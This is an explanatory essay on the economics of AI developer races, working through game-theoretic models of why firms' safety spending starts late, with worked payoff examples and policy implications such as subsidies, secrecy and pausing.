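# Why AI Safety Investment Tends to Lag Until Capabilities Become Risky

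## What the argument claims, and the terms it needs

AI safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time used to lower the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. It covers testing models before release, research into why models behave in ways their makers did not intend, and protection against theft and misuse. The companies that build the most advanced systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set their own safety budgets while competing in a race, meaning a contest in which a developer's reward depends on being ahead of its rivals. According to one argument about incentives, developers in this race start safety work late because it brings them little while AI systems are not yet dangerous. Some versions of the argument also cover academic researchers, who compete for publications and posts instead of customers. The formal versions are based on the economics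 of patent races.

In a hypothetical case, two firms, A and B, are setting this year's safety budgets. A year's safety programme would cost either firm $30 million, mostly through delay, since engineers and chips used for testing can't be used to improve the model, and some customers will go to whichever firm releases first. One firm's programme benefits both firms, because it lowers the chance of an accident that would turn customers and regulators against the whole industry. This year's models can do little damage, so that benefit is worth only $1 million to each firm, and neither pays for the programme. A few years later, with more capable models, the same programme is worth $20 million a year to each firm. Either firm would still be spending $30 million to get back $20 million, so both keep waiting, even though together they would gain $40 million from every $30 million spent.

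### The argument in five premises

1. Below some level of capability, safety work prevents little harm.
2. Safety work costs a developer speed, and the developer feels that cost at once.
3. Much of the benefit goes to rivals and to the public.
4. So each developer waits.
5. Once danger arrives, developers cannot quickly catch up on the safety work they put off.

Premise 1 depends on a risk threshold, a capability level above which the danger is large enough to affect a developer's choices. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the strictest version of this idea. In its model, the risk of disaster is exactly zero while the frontier, the capability of the most advanced system any developer has built, stays at or below the level that safety research and institutions can handle. Real systems do some harm at every level, so the premise has to be that below the threshold,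 safety work prevents little harm relative to its cost. Economists usually express the danger as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time. In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 1 percent a month amounts to a probability of about 11 percent over a year.

The usual illustration of premise 2 is a delayed release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies lose more by developing carefully where being first is valuable, but concedes that being first may not be valuable. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and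 enter a market they understand better. Premise 2 is weak where late entrants have a large advantage.

Premise 3 combines two ideas from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, including people who had never bought a Volkswagen. A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for detecting models that deceive their testers would be a public good, and even a firm that had spent nothing on it could use it. Safety work also benefits rivals when the hazard is shared, meaning that a disaster caused by any one developer would harm them all.

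### Why each developer waits

A payoff table shows how premise 4 follows from the first three. The table is for the year when a programme is worth $20 million to each firm, whichever firm pays for it. All amounts are profits in millions of dollars.

| | B funds a programme | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A funds a programme** | A 110, B 110 | A 90, B 120 |
| **A waits** | A 120, B 90 | A 100, B 100 |

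If B funds a programme, A earns 120 by waiting and 110 by funding one too. If B waits, A earns 100 by waiting and 90 by funding one alone. A does better by waiting in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both wait and earn 100, although each would earn 110 if both funded programmes. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

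The table also shows when the firms are late. If a programme costs *c* a year and brings each of *n* firms a yearly benefit of *b*, the firms acting together would fund it as soon as *nb* exceeds *c*, but a firm acting alone waits until *b* exceeds *c*. With two firms and a cost of $30 million, they would start together once the benefit to each passed $15 million, but alone only once it passed $30 million. If growing danger doubles the benefit every year, the two firms start one year later than they would jointly choose, and four firms would start two years late. When the benefit was only $1 million, a single owner of both firms would also have waited, so the delay was not a failure of coordination.

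A race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, depending on how much damage it threatens. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that arrives first receives *F* and the other receives *S*, and both suffer damage *D* if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x* of arriving first, where *x* is below one half. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) is greater than *D*. With prizes of 100 and 20 and a one-in-four chance for the slower country, the left side is 20. Damage above 20 makes the race a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria and each country's choice depends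 on what it expects the other to do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same division between firms. At low risk, a firm keeps developing regardless of its rival, and at high risk, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops. The prisoner's dilemma therefore applies mainly while the danger is still modest, which is also the period the lag argument is about.

### What would make lateness harmful

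Premises 1 to 4 imply only that safety investment starts late. Suppose a safety programme protects both firms from the day one of them pays for it. Then waiting below the risk threshold does them no harm, because they can get the programme's full protection as soon as it is worth its price. They do lose something during the year in which the programme's value to each firm rises from $15 million to $30 million, but that loss comes from spending too little on a present danger, and they can end it whenever they agree to pay.

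Now suppose that a programme takes three years to show results, and that more spending cannot shorten the delay. Firms that start when it is worth $30 million a year to each of them get their protection when it is worth $240 million. This delay is premise 5, and the harm of waiting for danger to appear depends on it. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, uses the term serial depth for work whose stages have to follow one another, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so that extra workers cannot do them at the same time. Gan makes a related assumption in his model, where safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later level of capability, so missing a year of research early leaves all later systems more dangerous. Neither work proves the premise. Ord describes serial depth as the factor he is least certain of, and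 the business examples he knows suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Premises 4 and 5 are also in tension. If safety work takes years, a far-sighted firm has a selfish reason to begin before the danger arrives. That reason is weakened because the firm still gets back only its own share of the benefit, and because it discounts, meaning that it values a future dollar less than a present one. At 10 percent a year, $20 million five years from now is worth about $12.4 million today. How early a self-interested firm would begin therefore depends on numbers that the premises alone do not supply.

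### Three meanings of "lag"

People who say that safety lags may have any of three comparisons in mind.

Safety investment can lag behind risk, meaning that staff, budgets and precautions grow only after systems have become able to do harm. Researchers can detect this lag by comparing dated records of safety effort with a measure of capability or a list of incidents. They cannot conclude from the lag alone that an earlier start would have been better, since a sensible planner might have chosen the same dates.

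Safety investment can be low relative to the coordinated benchmark, which is what the firms would choose if one rule, set for their joint benefit, bound them all. A theorist can calculate this benchmark inside a model, and an experimenter can build it into a laboratory game by fixing the payoffs, but nobody can observe it in company records. As Gan points out, even this benchmark is not the social ideal, because it leaves out consumers and everyone else who has no stake in the firms. Firms that meet it could therefore still invest too little for the public.

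Safety investment can also be low relative to capability spending. This comparison is the easiest to make, using budgets, headcounts and publication counts, but it is the least informative, because a safety share of 5 percent might be more than enough for a harmless product and far too little for a dangerous one.

In the strict sense, safety investment lags when it comes later, relative to the growth of risk, than the firms would jointly choose. Establishing this requires both records, which provide the dates, and models and experiments, which provide the benchmark of what the firms would jointly choose. How far results from a laboratory game apply to a real company is a matter of judgement.

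### Spending on safety and slowing down

Spending on safety and slowing down are separate decisions, even though safety work can slow development. A firm can slow down without hiring any safety researchers, and it can expand its safety work without slowing down by using chips that would otherwise serve customers. In Gan's accounting, a developer divides its computing power among customer services, capability research and safety research, and only a cut in capability research slows progress at the frontier. Slowing down does not necessarily lower the risk. It gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also means more months at each level of danger, so whether delay helps depends on which effect is larger.

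Many race models contain only one of these choices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, subtract a team's safety level from its capability to get its score in the race, so each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. Teams choose that level once, so the model can't distinguish starting early from starting late. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose only their speed, while safety advances at a fixed rate the firms don't control. Gan likewise holds safety effort fixed while developers choose how much research to do. In Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms choose their safety spending but not their pace. A theorem about racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (slowing or pausing so that safety can keep up) is therefore weak evidence about safety budgets, and vice versa.

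The same distinction applies to policy, which can slow capability development or add safety measures. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed later that month, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not address how fast they develop capabilities.

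### Who accepts which premise

The main positions differ on whether safety investment comes late and, separately, on whether that lateness is a mistake. Defenders of the lag argument accept all five premises and answer yes to both questions.

A second group expects safety work to start late and does not object. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by the research group AI Impacts, the economist Robin Hanson said that most problems should wait until they appear in substantial form, and that resources saved until then accomplish more. According to AI Impacts' summary, he expects concrete signs of trouble before it is too late, which contradicts premise 5. Ord gives a reason to hold a stronger version of premise 1 than the lag argument uses. He says people are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so early work may address the wrong problem altogether. He still wants some early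 research, because of serial depth. None of this reasoning depends on a race, since a single careful developer with no rivals would also wait. The two positions therefore cannot be distinguished by a record of late spending alone.

The remaining position is that firms do not wait at all. Its proponents reject premise 3, and premise 4 with it. They argue that unsafe products lose customers, damage reputations and bring lawsuits and regulation, so the firm bears enough of the harm to make early safety work profitable. They also dispute premise 1 for everyday failures. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which hurts the agency's reputation at today's level of capability. Askell and colleagues accept that these pressures work in most industries but doubt that they are strong enough in AI, where buyers can hardly judge how safe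 a system is and many of the victims would not be customers. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors and excludes the catastrophic risks for which the lag argument matters most.

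## The case that rivalry reduces safety

The formal argument descends from models of patent races, in which several firms fund research towards the same invention and the first to finish takes most of the reward. Fudenberg and Koh trace the first models to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who studied how market structure affects the intensity and speed of research. Each firm in those models makes a single investment decision. Later models by Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) let firms observe and respond to each other's progress, so a firm that had fallen behind might overtake its rival or become discouraged.

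In a patent race, haste at worst wastes money. Models of an AI race add a shared hazard, and in many of them a firm can also move faster by taking fewer precautions.

### Two teams and a lead

Armstrong and colleagues published their model in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016, three years after the technical report, and later researchers have extended it. Each team has a capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, whatever safety levels the losers chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

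A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Enmity can be purely commercial. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give a weak first-mover advantage as one reason for low enmity, so *e* is roughly the share of the prize that a firm forfeits by coming second. They also point out that any event that wipes out every firm's gains counts as a disaster, even a complete ban on the technology.

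Suppose that there are two teams, that both know both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up its deficit in capability by taking fewer precautions. Winning in that way would bring it a payoff of almost *s* − Δ, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win would bring it (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore gains by undercutting the leader if

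*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

Cancelling *s* from both sides leaves *es* > Δ, so undercutting pays when

*s* > Δ/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as possible, since its payoff if it wins equals its safety level. But any level above Δ/*e* would give the runner-up a reason to undercut it, so the leader chooses exactly Δ/*e*, or total safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

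With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The runner-up is then indifferent between winning and losing. It could win with a safety level just under 0.2, for a payoff just under 0.2, or lose and get half of 0.4, or 0.2. At an enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing to the runner-up, so it would undercut the leader whenever doing so left it some chance of success. The leader has to lower its safety to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

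If an agreement bound both teams to total safety, the leader would still be 0.2 ahead and win. At enmity 0.5, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. At enmity 1, where rivalry is fiercest, only the leader would gain, from 0.2 to 1. The runner-up would get nothing with or without the agreement, so it would have no reason to sign.

Bova and colleagues study one way of giving the runner-up a stake. Under a windfall clause, which other researchers proposed in 2020, firms pledge to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. If the two teams pledge half, and each values a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar it keeps, an enmity of 1 has the effect of an enmity of 0.625. The leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32, and both teams gain, the leader getting about 0.26 instead of 0.2 and the runner-up about 0.10 instead of nothing.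 The clause depends on trust that the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

In this model, the only downside of precautions is that they slow a team down relative to its rivals. A team with no rivals would therefore choose total safety. Because the model assumes that rivalry causes the whole safety shortfall, it cannot be used to estimate how much rivalry contributes in practice. Real safety work also costs money and delays revenue, even for a monopolist.

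### More rivals and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability largely decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. The percentages below come from setting μ to 2 and enmity to 1 in their formulas.

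| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team knows all capabilities** | 42% | 67% |

The effect of extra teams is clearest when no team has any information. Each of *n* teams then has a one-in-*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also raises the chance of disaster, but its own precautions matter only if it wins, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of μ/(*en*), again capped at 1. When there are more teams, each takes fewer precautions because it is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster itself.

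When every team knows every team's capabilities, extra teams reduce safety by narrowing the gap between the top two, on which the leader's safety depends. With *n* teams and capabilities spread over a range μ, that gap averages μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues find one case in which adding teams reduces the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks, but they are less likely to win when there are more teams. If capability matters enough, this effect outweighs the extra pressure to take risks. With a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. They still conclude that merging teams is usually safer, and that splitting a team would help only in very specific situations.

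The table also shows, more surprisingly, that danger grows as teams learn more about capabilities. This makes such knowledge an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads. A team that knows nothing about the field has little to gain from cutting corners, because a small cut will seldom change who wins. But if two teams know they are level, each will cut its precautions to almost nothing.

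Disaster is always least likely in the model when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but nobody could easily bring that about. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on the conditions. With a μ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, two teams face a 56 percent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both capabilities are known to both teams. Whether secrecy about capabilities is advisable would therefore depend on how bitter the rivalry is and how much capability counts. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams may need to reach any agreement.

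### When luck helps to decide the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even the smallest lead in score guarantees winning the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for states racing to implement a dangerous military technology. In this paper, a race is more decisive the more a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. A preliminary draft of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), sets out the mathematics.

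In the draft, a number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A team whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 percent when *m* is 5 and 98 percent when *m* is 20. At infinite *m*, luck plays no part and the model is the same as the original. Emery and colleagues expect a decisive race if progress comes mostly from adding computing power to known algorithms, and a less decisive one if researchers are still unsure which algorithms will work.

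Their version also removes an ambiguity in the two-team result. In the original game, the runner-up loses at the safety level it chooses, so it could choose an even lower level without being worse off, and the leader would then have to lower its own safety too. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety could settle anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. When the runner-up has some chance of winning by luck, it has a reason to care about its own safety level, and Emery and colleagues prove that only one equilibrium remains in which neither team randomises. As the role of luck shrinks towards zero, the leader's safety approaches Δ/*e* and the runner-up's approaches (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, which are 0.4 and 0.2 in the example.

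For most values of the other quantities, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. The information hazard arises only when the race is very decisive. Competitors who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart, and then both can relax, or that they are nearly level, and then both cut corners. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6, and it made the race safer below that. As luck matters more, teams that know they are far apart quickly raise their safety, because cutting corners would rarely change the result, while teams that don't know where they stand keep taking risks because they can't rule out a close race.

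Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar view of secrecy in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, although the firms in their model choose their speed rather than their level of safety. A firm that can hide its newest capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. This finding and the result for less decisive races considerably weaken the case for secrecy. Emery and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that competing firms and states start with private knowledge, so the practical choice is usually whether to disclose it.

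They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count, since a losing team's system could do serious harm as well. Overall safety becomes a weighted average of the teams' safety levels, and for plausible weights, the danger grows as the loser's weight increases. Losers tend to be weaker teams, which take fewer precautions. Each team can also rely on the other's precautions and take fewer of its own. This is the free-riding behind premise 3, a separate cause of low safety that adds to the effect of racing.

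Emery and colleagues use the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, as a historical case. The project physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery and colleagues attribute the decision to press on partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it had become apparent that Germany would lose. Rivalry with Germany cannot explain those later risks.

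### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

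Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter the market. Five firms with 20 researchers each would thus have fewer people working on safety in total than two firms with 50 each. Development speeds up, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it comes.

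When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race towards AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. As an invented example, suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that it has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 100. If the winner gets the 100 only when there is no catastrophe, its expected payoff is 40 − 60, or −20. A firm that drops out while the others carry on has an expected payoff of −60. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, and a firm without rivals would not build it, but if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather do so itself.

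UChicago Harris offers this as an explanation of why some heads of AI companies publicly warn of catastrophe while investing billions in development. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because common rules would relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. The model fits that behaviour, but so would the simpler explanation that executives believe their own company is more careful than its rivals.

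*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a separate model. Firms hurry to deploy AGI despite a negative expected value under conditions the paper calls the "suicide region," which widens as the shared catastrophe gets worse. This seems to conflict with Abraham and colleagues' finding that enough damage turns a race into a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is possible. The two results are partly compatible, because greater damage gives more races a negative expected value but does not deter a firm that expects the catastrophe to happen whatever it does. The models differ on whether one firm's restraint would change what the others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it can, because firms watch each other and respond, and a firm that pauses on its own can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster.

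Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect that if one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors will slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This could not happen in the prisoner's dilemma between firms A and B, because B did better by waiting whatever A did. In a race, B's best speed depends on A's, so B has less need to hurry when A slows down. The difficulty is making the commitment credible. Competitors have little reason to slow down if the firm can quietly drop its promise when one of them catches up.

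In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the critical number of firms. Above that number, more resources raise the chance of catastrophe. With few firms, they can lower that chance, because each developer can put resources into safety as well as capability. A government that restricted access to AI chips might therefore make a crowded industry safer but a concentrated one more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A publicly funded project that put safety before speed could also help, partly by encouraging private developers to be more cautious.

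### The price of computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competitors that buy computing power for both performance and safety. In this model too, more expensive computing power can make systems safer or less safe. When the competitors are alike, a higher price makes them safer if and only if performance scales faster than safety, roughly meaning that extra inputs add proportionally more to performance than to safety. Suppose firms respond to a price rise by halving their inputs, which cuts performance to a quarter of its former level but safety only to a half. Their systems are then weaker but safer for their level of performance. If safety instead falls to a quarter and performance to a half, the price rise has made the systems less safe.

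Which case applies is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of safety work. Automated testing may grow almost in step with computing power, while research that depends on the judgement of a few specialists may not. If so, a tax on chips would harm the testing more than the specialists' research.

The effect of subsidies on safety is no more predictable, because it depends on who receives them. A large enough subsidy to a single competitor can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily low, and subsidising the more productive competitor is often safer than giving the same money to the others. In the two-team model, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, adding 0.2 to the leader's capability doubles its safety from 0.4 to 0.8, while adding 0.2 to the runner-up's capability erases the lead and reduces safety to zero.

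Subsidizing the most careful AI developer could reduce safety even if the government identifies that developer correctly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that such a subsidy typically helps if the developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, meaning it believes safety is harder to achieve. If the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often reduces safety. One plausible reason is that helping a slightly more careful firm catch up intensifies the race, which does more harm than the firm's own caution can offset.

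### One choice, made once

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh class the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as a static game too, and Emery and colleagues call their own setting static. These models can therefore explain why there is too little safety, but not why it comes late.

The two-team model also has no risk threshold. A team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins, however low its capability, so premise 1's reason for waiting, that weak systems do little harm, does not apply. The model does support premise 2, that safety slows development, and the claim that rivals will choose less safety than they would jointly want.

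Solving a static model repeatedly with changing inputs gives a rough history of a race, but that history differs from the one in the lag argument. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as its lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly, then a little more in response to the others, until they reach the equilibrium. Such firms start out careful and become careless as the race tightens, whereas firms in the lag argument do little about safety at first and more once the danger is plain. To produce the second history, a model would need to include a danger that grows with capability and firms that can revise their decisions as it grows.

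## The case that firms wait for the danger

The level of danger at which a firm pays for safety depends on how much the firm could lose, how far a safety programme lowers the risk and how much it costs to delay the firm's models. Suppose a disaster would cost a firm all of the $100 billion it has at stake. A safety programme would halve the chance of a disaster this year, but it would also delay the firm's next model, at a cost of $1 billion. If the chance is 1 percent, the programme lowers it by half a percentage point, which is worth $500 million to the firm. That is less than the delay costs, so the firm does not pay. At 2 percent the programme is worth exactly what it costs, and above 2 percent the firm pays.

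Suppose that three such firms each cause a third of the hazard. One firm's programme halves only its own third, which lowers the total by a sixth, so the firm breaks even when the total hazard is 6 percent instead of 2. If one rule bound all three, they would start their programmes at 2 percent, as a single firm would. Without the rule, if the hazard doubles every year, they start about 19 months later, which is a lag in the strict sense.

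The break-even thresholds depend on the cost of delay as a share of what is at stake. For a firm with $1 trillion at stake and a delay costing $10 billion, they are still 2 and 6 percent. Rising valuations therefore bring safety work forward only if the cost of delay grows more slowly than they do.

This calculation takes the hazard as given, but firms in a race raise it themselves by advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, and they can also stop doing so.

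### How far firms go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same speed, where each chooses only when to stop and can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The risk of a disaster depends on the capability frontier, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing new capabilities, not from using existing ones, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from the systems they have.

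Under these assumptions, a firm continues development until the hazard is as large as the proportional gain in profit from going further. If another month of work would raise all the firm's later profits by 3 percent but carry a 1 percent chance of ending them, the firm expects to be about 2 percent better off and continues. Fast growth can justify large risks. If another year of development would double its profits, the firm would accept up to a 50 percent chance of disaster in that year. The model counts only expected profits, and a firm that also cared about harm to the public would stop earlier.

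The gain from further development depends on how far the rival has advanced, and the model does not always determine exactly where two rivals stop. But Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier ends up between two limits. The upper limit is the point at which a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to advance no further. That expectation is too optimistic while both are advancing, so a firm that would stop even then has no good reason to continue. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In the model, a more advanced rival never makes further development less worthwhile, so the last firm to stop gets at least that far.

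Suppose, for example, that two firms compete for a prize of fixed size. If firm A has capability *a* and firm B has capability *b*, A's share of the prize is

exp(0.2*a*) / (exp(0.2*a*) + exp(0.2*b*))

where exp is the exponential function. Economists call this a logit rule, and 0.2 is its sensitivity, which measures how strongly a lead affects the shares. Firms that are level get half each, and a lead of one unit brings 55 percent. Under this rule, more capability raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.2 times its rival's share. Let each unit of capability take one unit of time, and let the hazard be 0.01 times the frontier.

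When the firms are level, the rate of gain is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the hazard reaches that rate at a capability of 10, the upper limit. If the rival is stuck at zero, its share shrinks as the other firm advances, so the leader has less left to gain, and the hazard equals the rate of gain at a capability of about 5.2. The frontier therefore ends between about 5.2 and 10. The total risk of disaster by then is about 13 percent at the lower limit and 39 percent at the upper one.

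The firms gain nothing jointly from taking that risk. The prize is fixed, so two equally capable firms each have half of it at a capability of 10, as they did at zero, and under the coordinated benchmark they would not advance at all. A growing prize gives them some joint reason to develop. If each unit of capability also made the prize 5 percent larger, firms that had to stop together would choose a capability of 5, but the race would take the frontier to between about 8.2 and 15.

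Unlike the one-shot models, this model produces the lag argument's sequence of events, at least for restraint. Firms advance at full speed while the hazard is low and stop once it matches what they have to gain. A higher hazard lowers both the point where full speed ends and the point where firms stop. The stopping point rises when a lead counts for more in the contest.

The firms don't need an agreement to stop at the upper limit, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. This reasoning holds only if each firm quickly notices what the other has done and trusts it to respond sensibly.

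### Slow news and doubtful rivals

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers as a sign that each firm would like to slow down only if its rivals did. A company risks little by making such statements, so they are weak evidence of what it would do.

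In one variation of the model, when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then the rival keeps advancing, so the firm that stopped falls further behind and the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, though there are still equilibria in which they stop.

How slowly news of a rival's halt must arrive for racing to continue depends on the hazard. Suppose a year's development raises a firm's own profit by 10 percent and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, and both firms discount at 10 percent a year. According to a formula in the paper, racing forever is then an equilibrium if the news takes more than seven years on average at a hazard of 12 percent a year, or more than fifteen years at 20 percent. Companies would notice a halt in a rival's releases much sooner, though confirming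 that secret development had also stopped could take longer.

A smaller problem remains even when firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped. Each firm would like the other to stop first, because the firm that continues extends its lead until it learns of the stop. Both may therefore continue for a while beyond the upper limit. When news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in learning of a stop.

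The outcome is worse in a further variation, where each firm thinks its rival may be an irrational type that never stops, whatever the danger. The first firm to stop then risks losing ground for nothing. With the same profits and discount rate as before, a hazard of 12 percent a year, and news that takes two years on average to arrive, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium unless each thinks the other is at least 53 percent likely to be rational.

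The required trust is much lower when racing is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard is so high that a race lasts only one unit of time on average. If news takes two units of time, rational firms always keep racing until disaster when each puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. When each puts the chance at 50 percent, the probability that they race forever is at most about 4 percent.

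Better monitoring can make matters worse in this example. Suppose each firm sees an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news takes three units of time, stopping together at an agreed date is still an equilibrium. If it takes one unit, that equilibrium disappears because each firm prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 0.6 units. A monitoring agreement between very distrustful rivals might therefore have to be fast to help.

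### A safety threshold that moves

In *Racing to Ruin*, systems of a given capability never become safer with time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh completed two months later, the safety threshold, meaning the highest safe level of capability, rises at a fixed rate. Firms can advance at any speed up to a maximum, and they can resume after a pause. If a firm pauses with a system above the threshold, the system remains dangerous until the threshold rises to meet it. When firms pace their development, equally capable firms at the threshold advance only as fast as it rises, while a leader may slow down until its rival catches up.

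Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Suppose also that both firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year and that the threshold rises half as fast as full-speed development. For simplicity, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The table applies the paper's formulas to two firms that both start at the threshold, and shows each firm's expected discounted profits as multiples of its current yearly profit.

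| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| **7%** | 8.3 | 10 | Either |
| **12%** | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing |

The two firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both pace. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth a year but exposes the firms to the hazard, so joint pacing is more profitable than joint racing once the hazard exceeds 5 percent.

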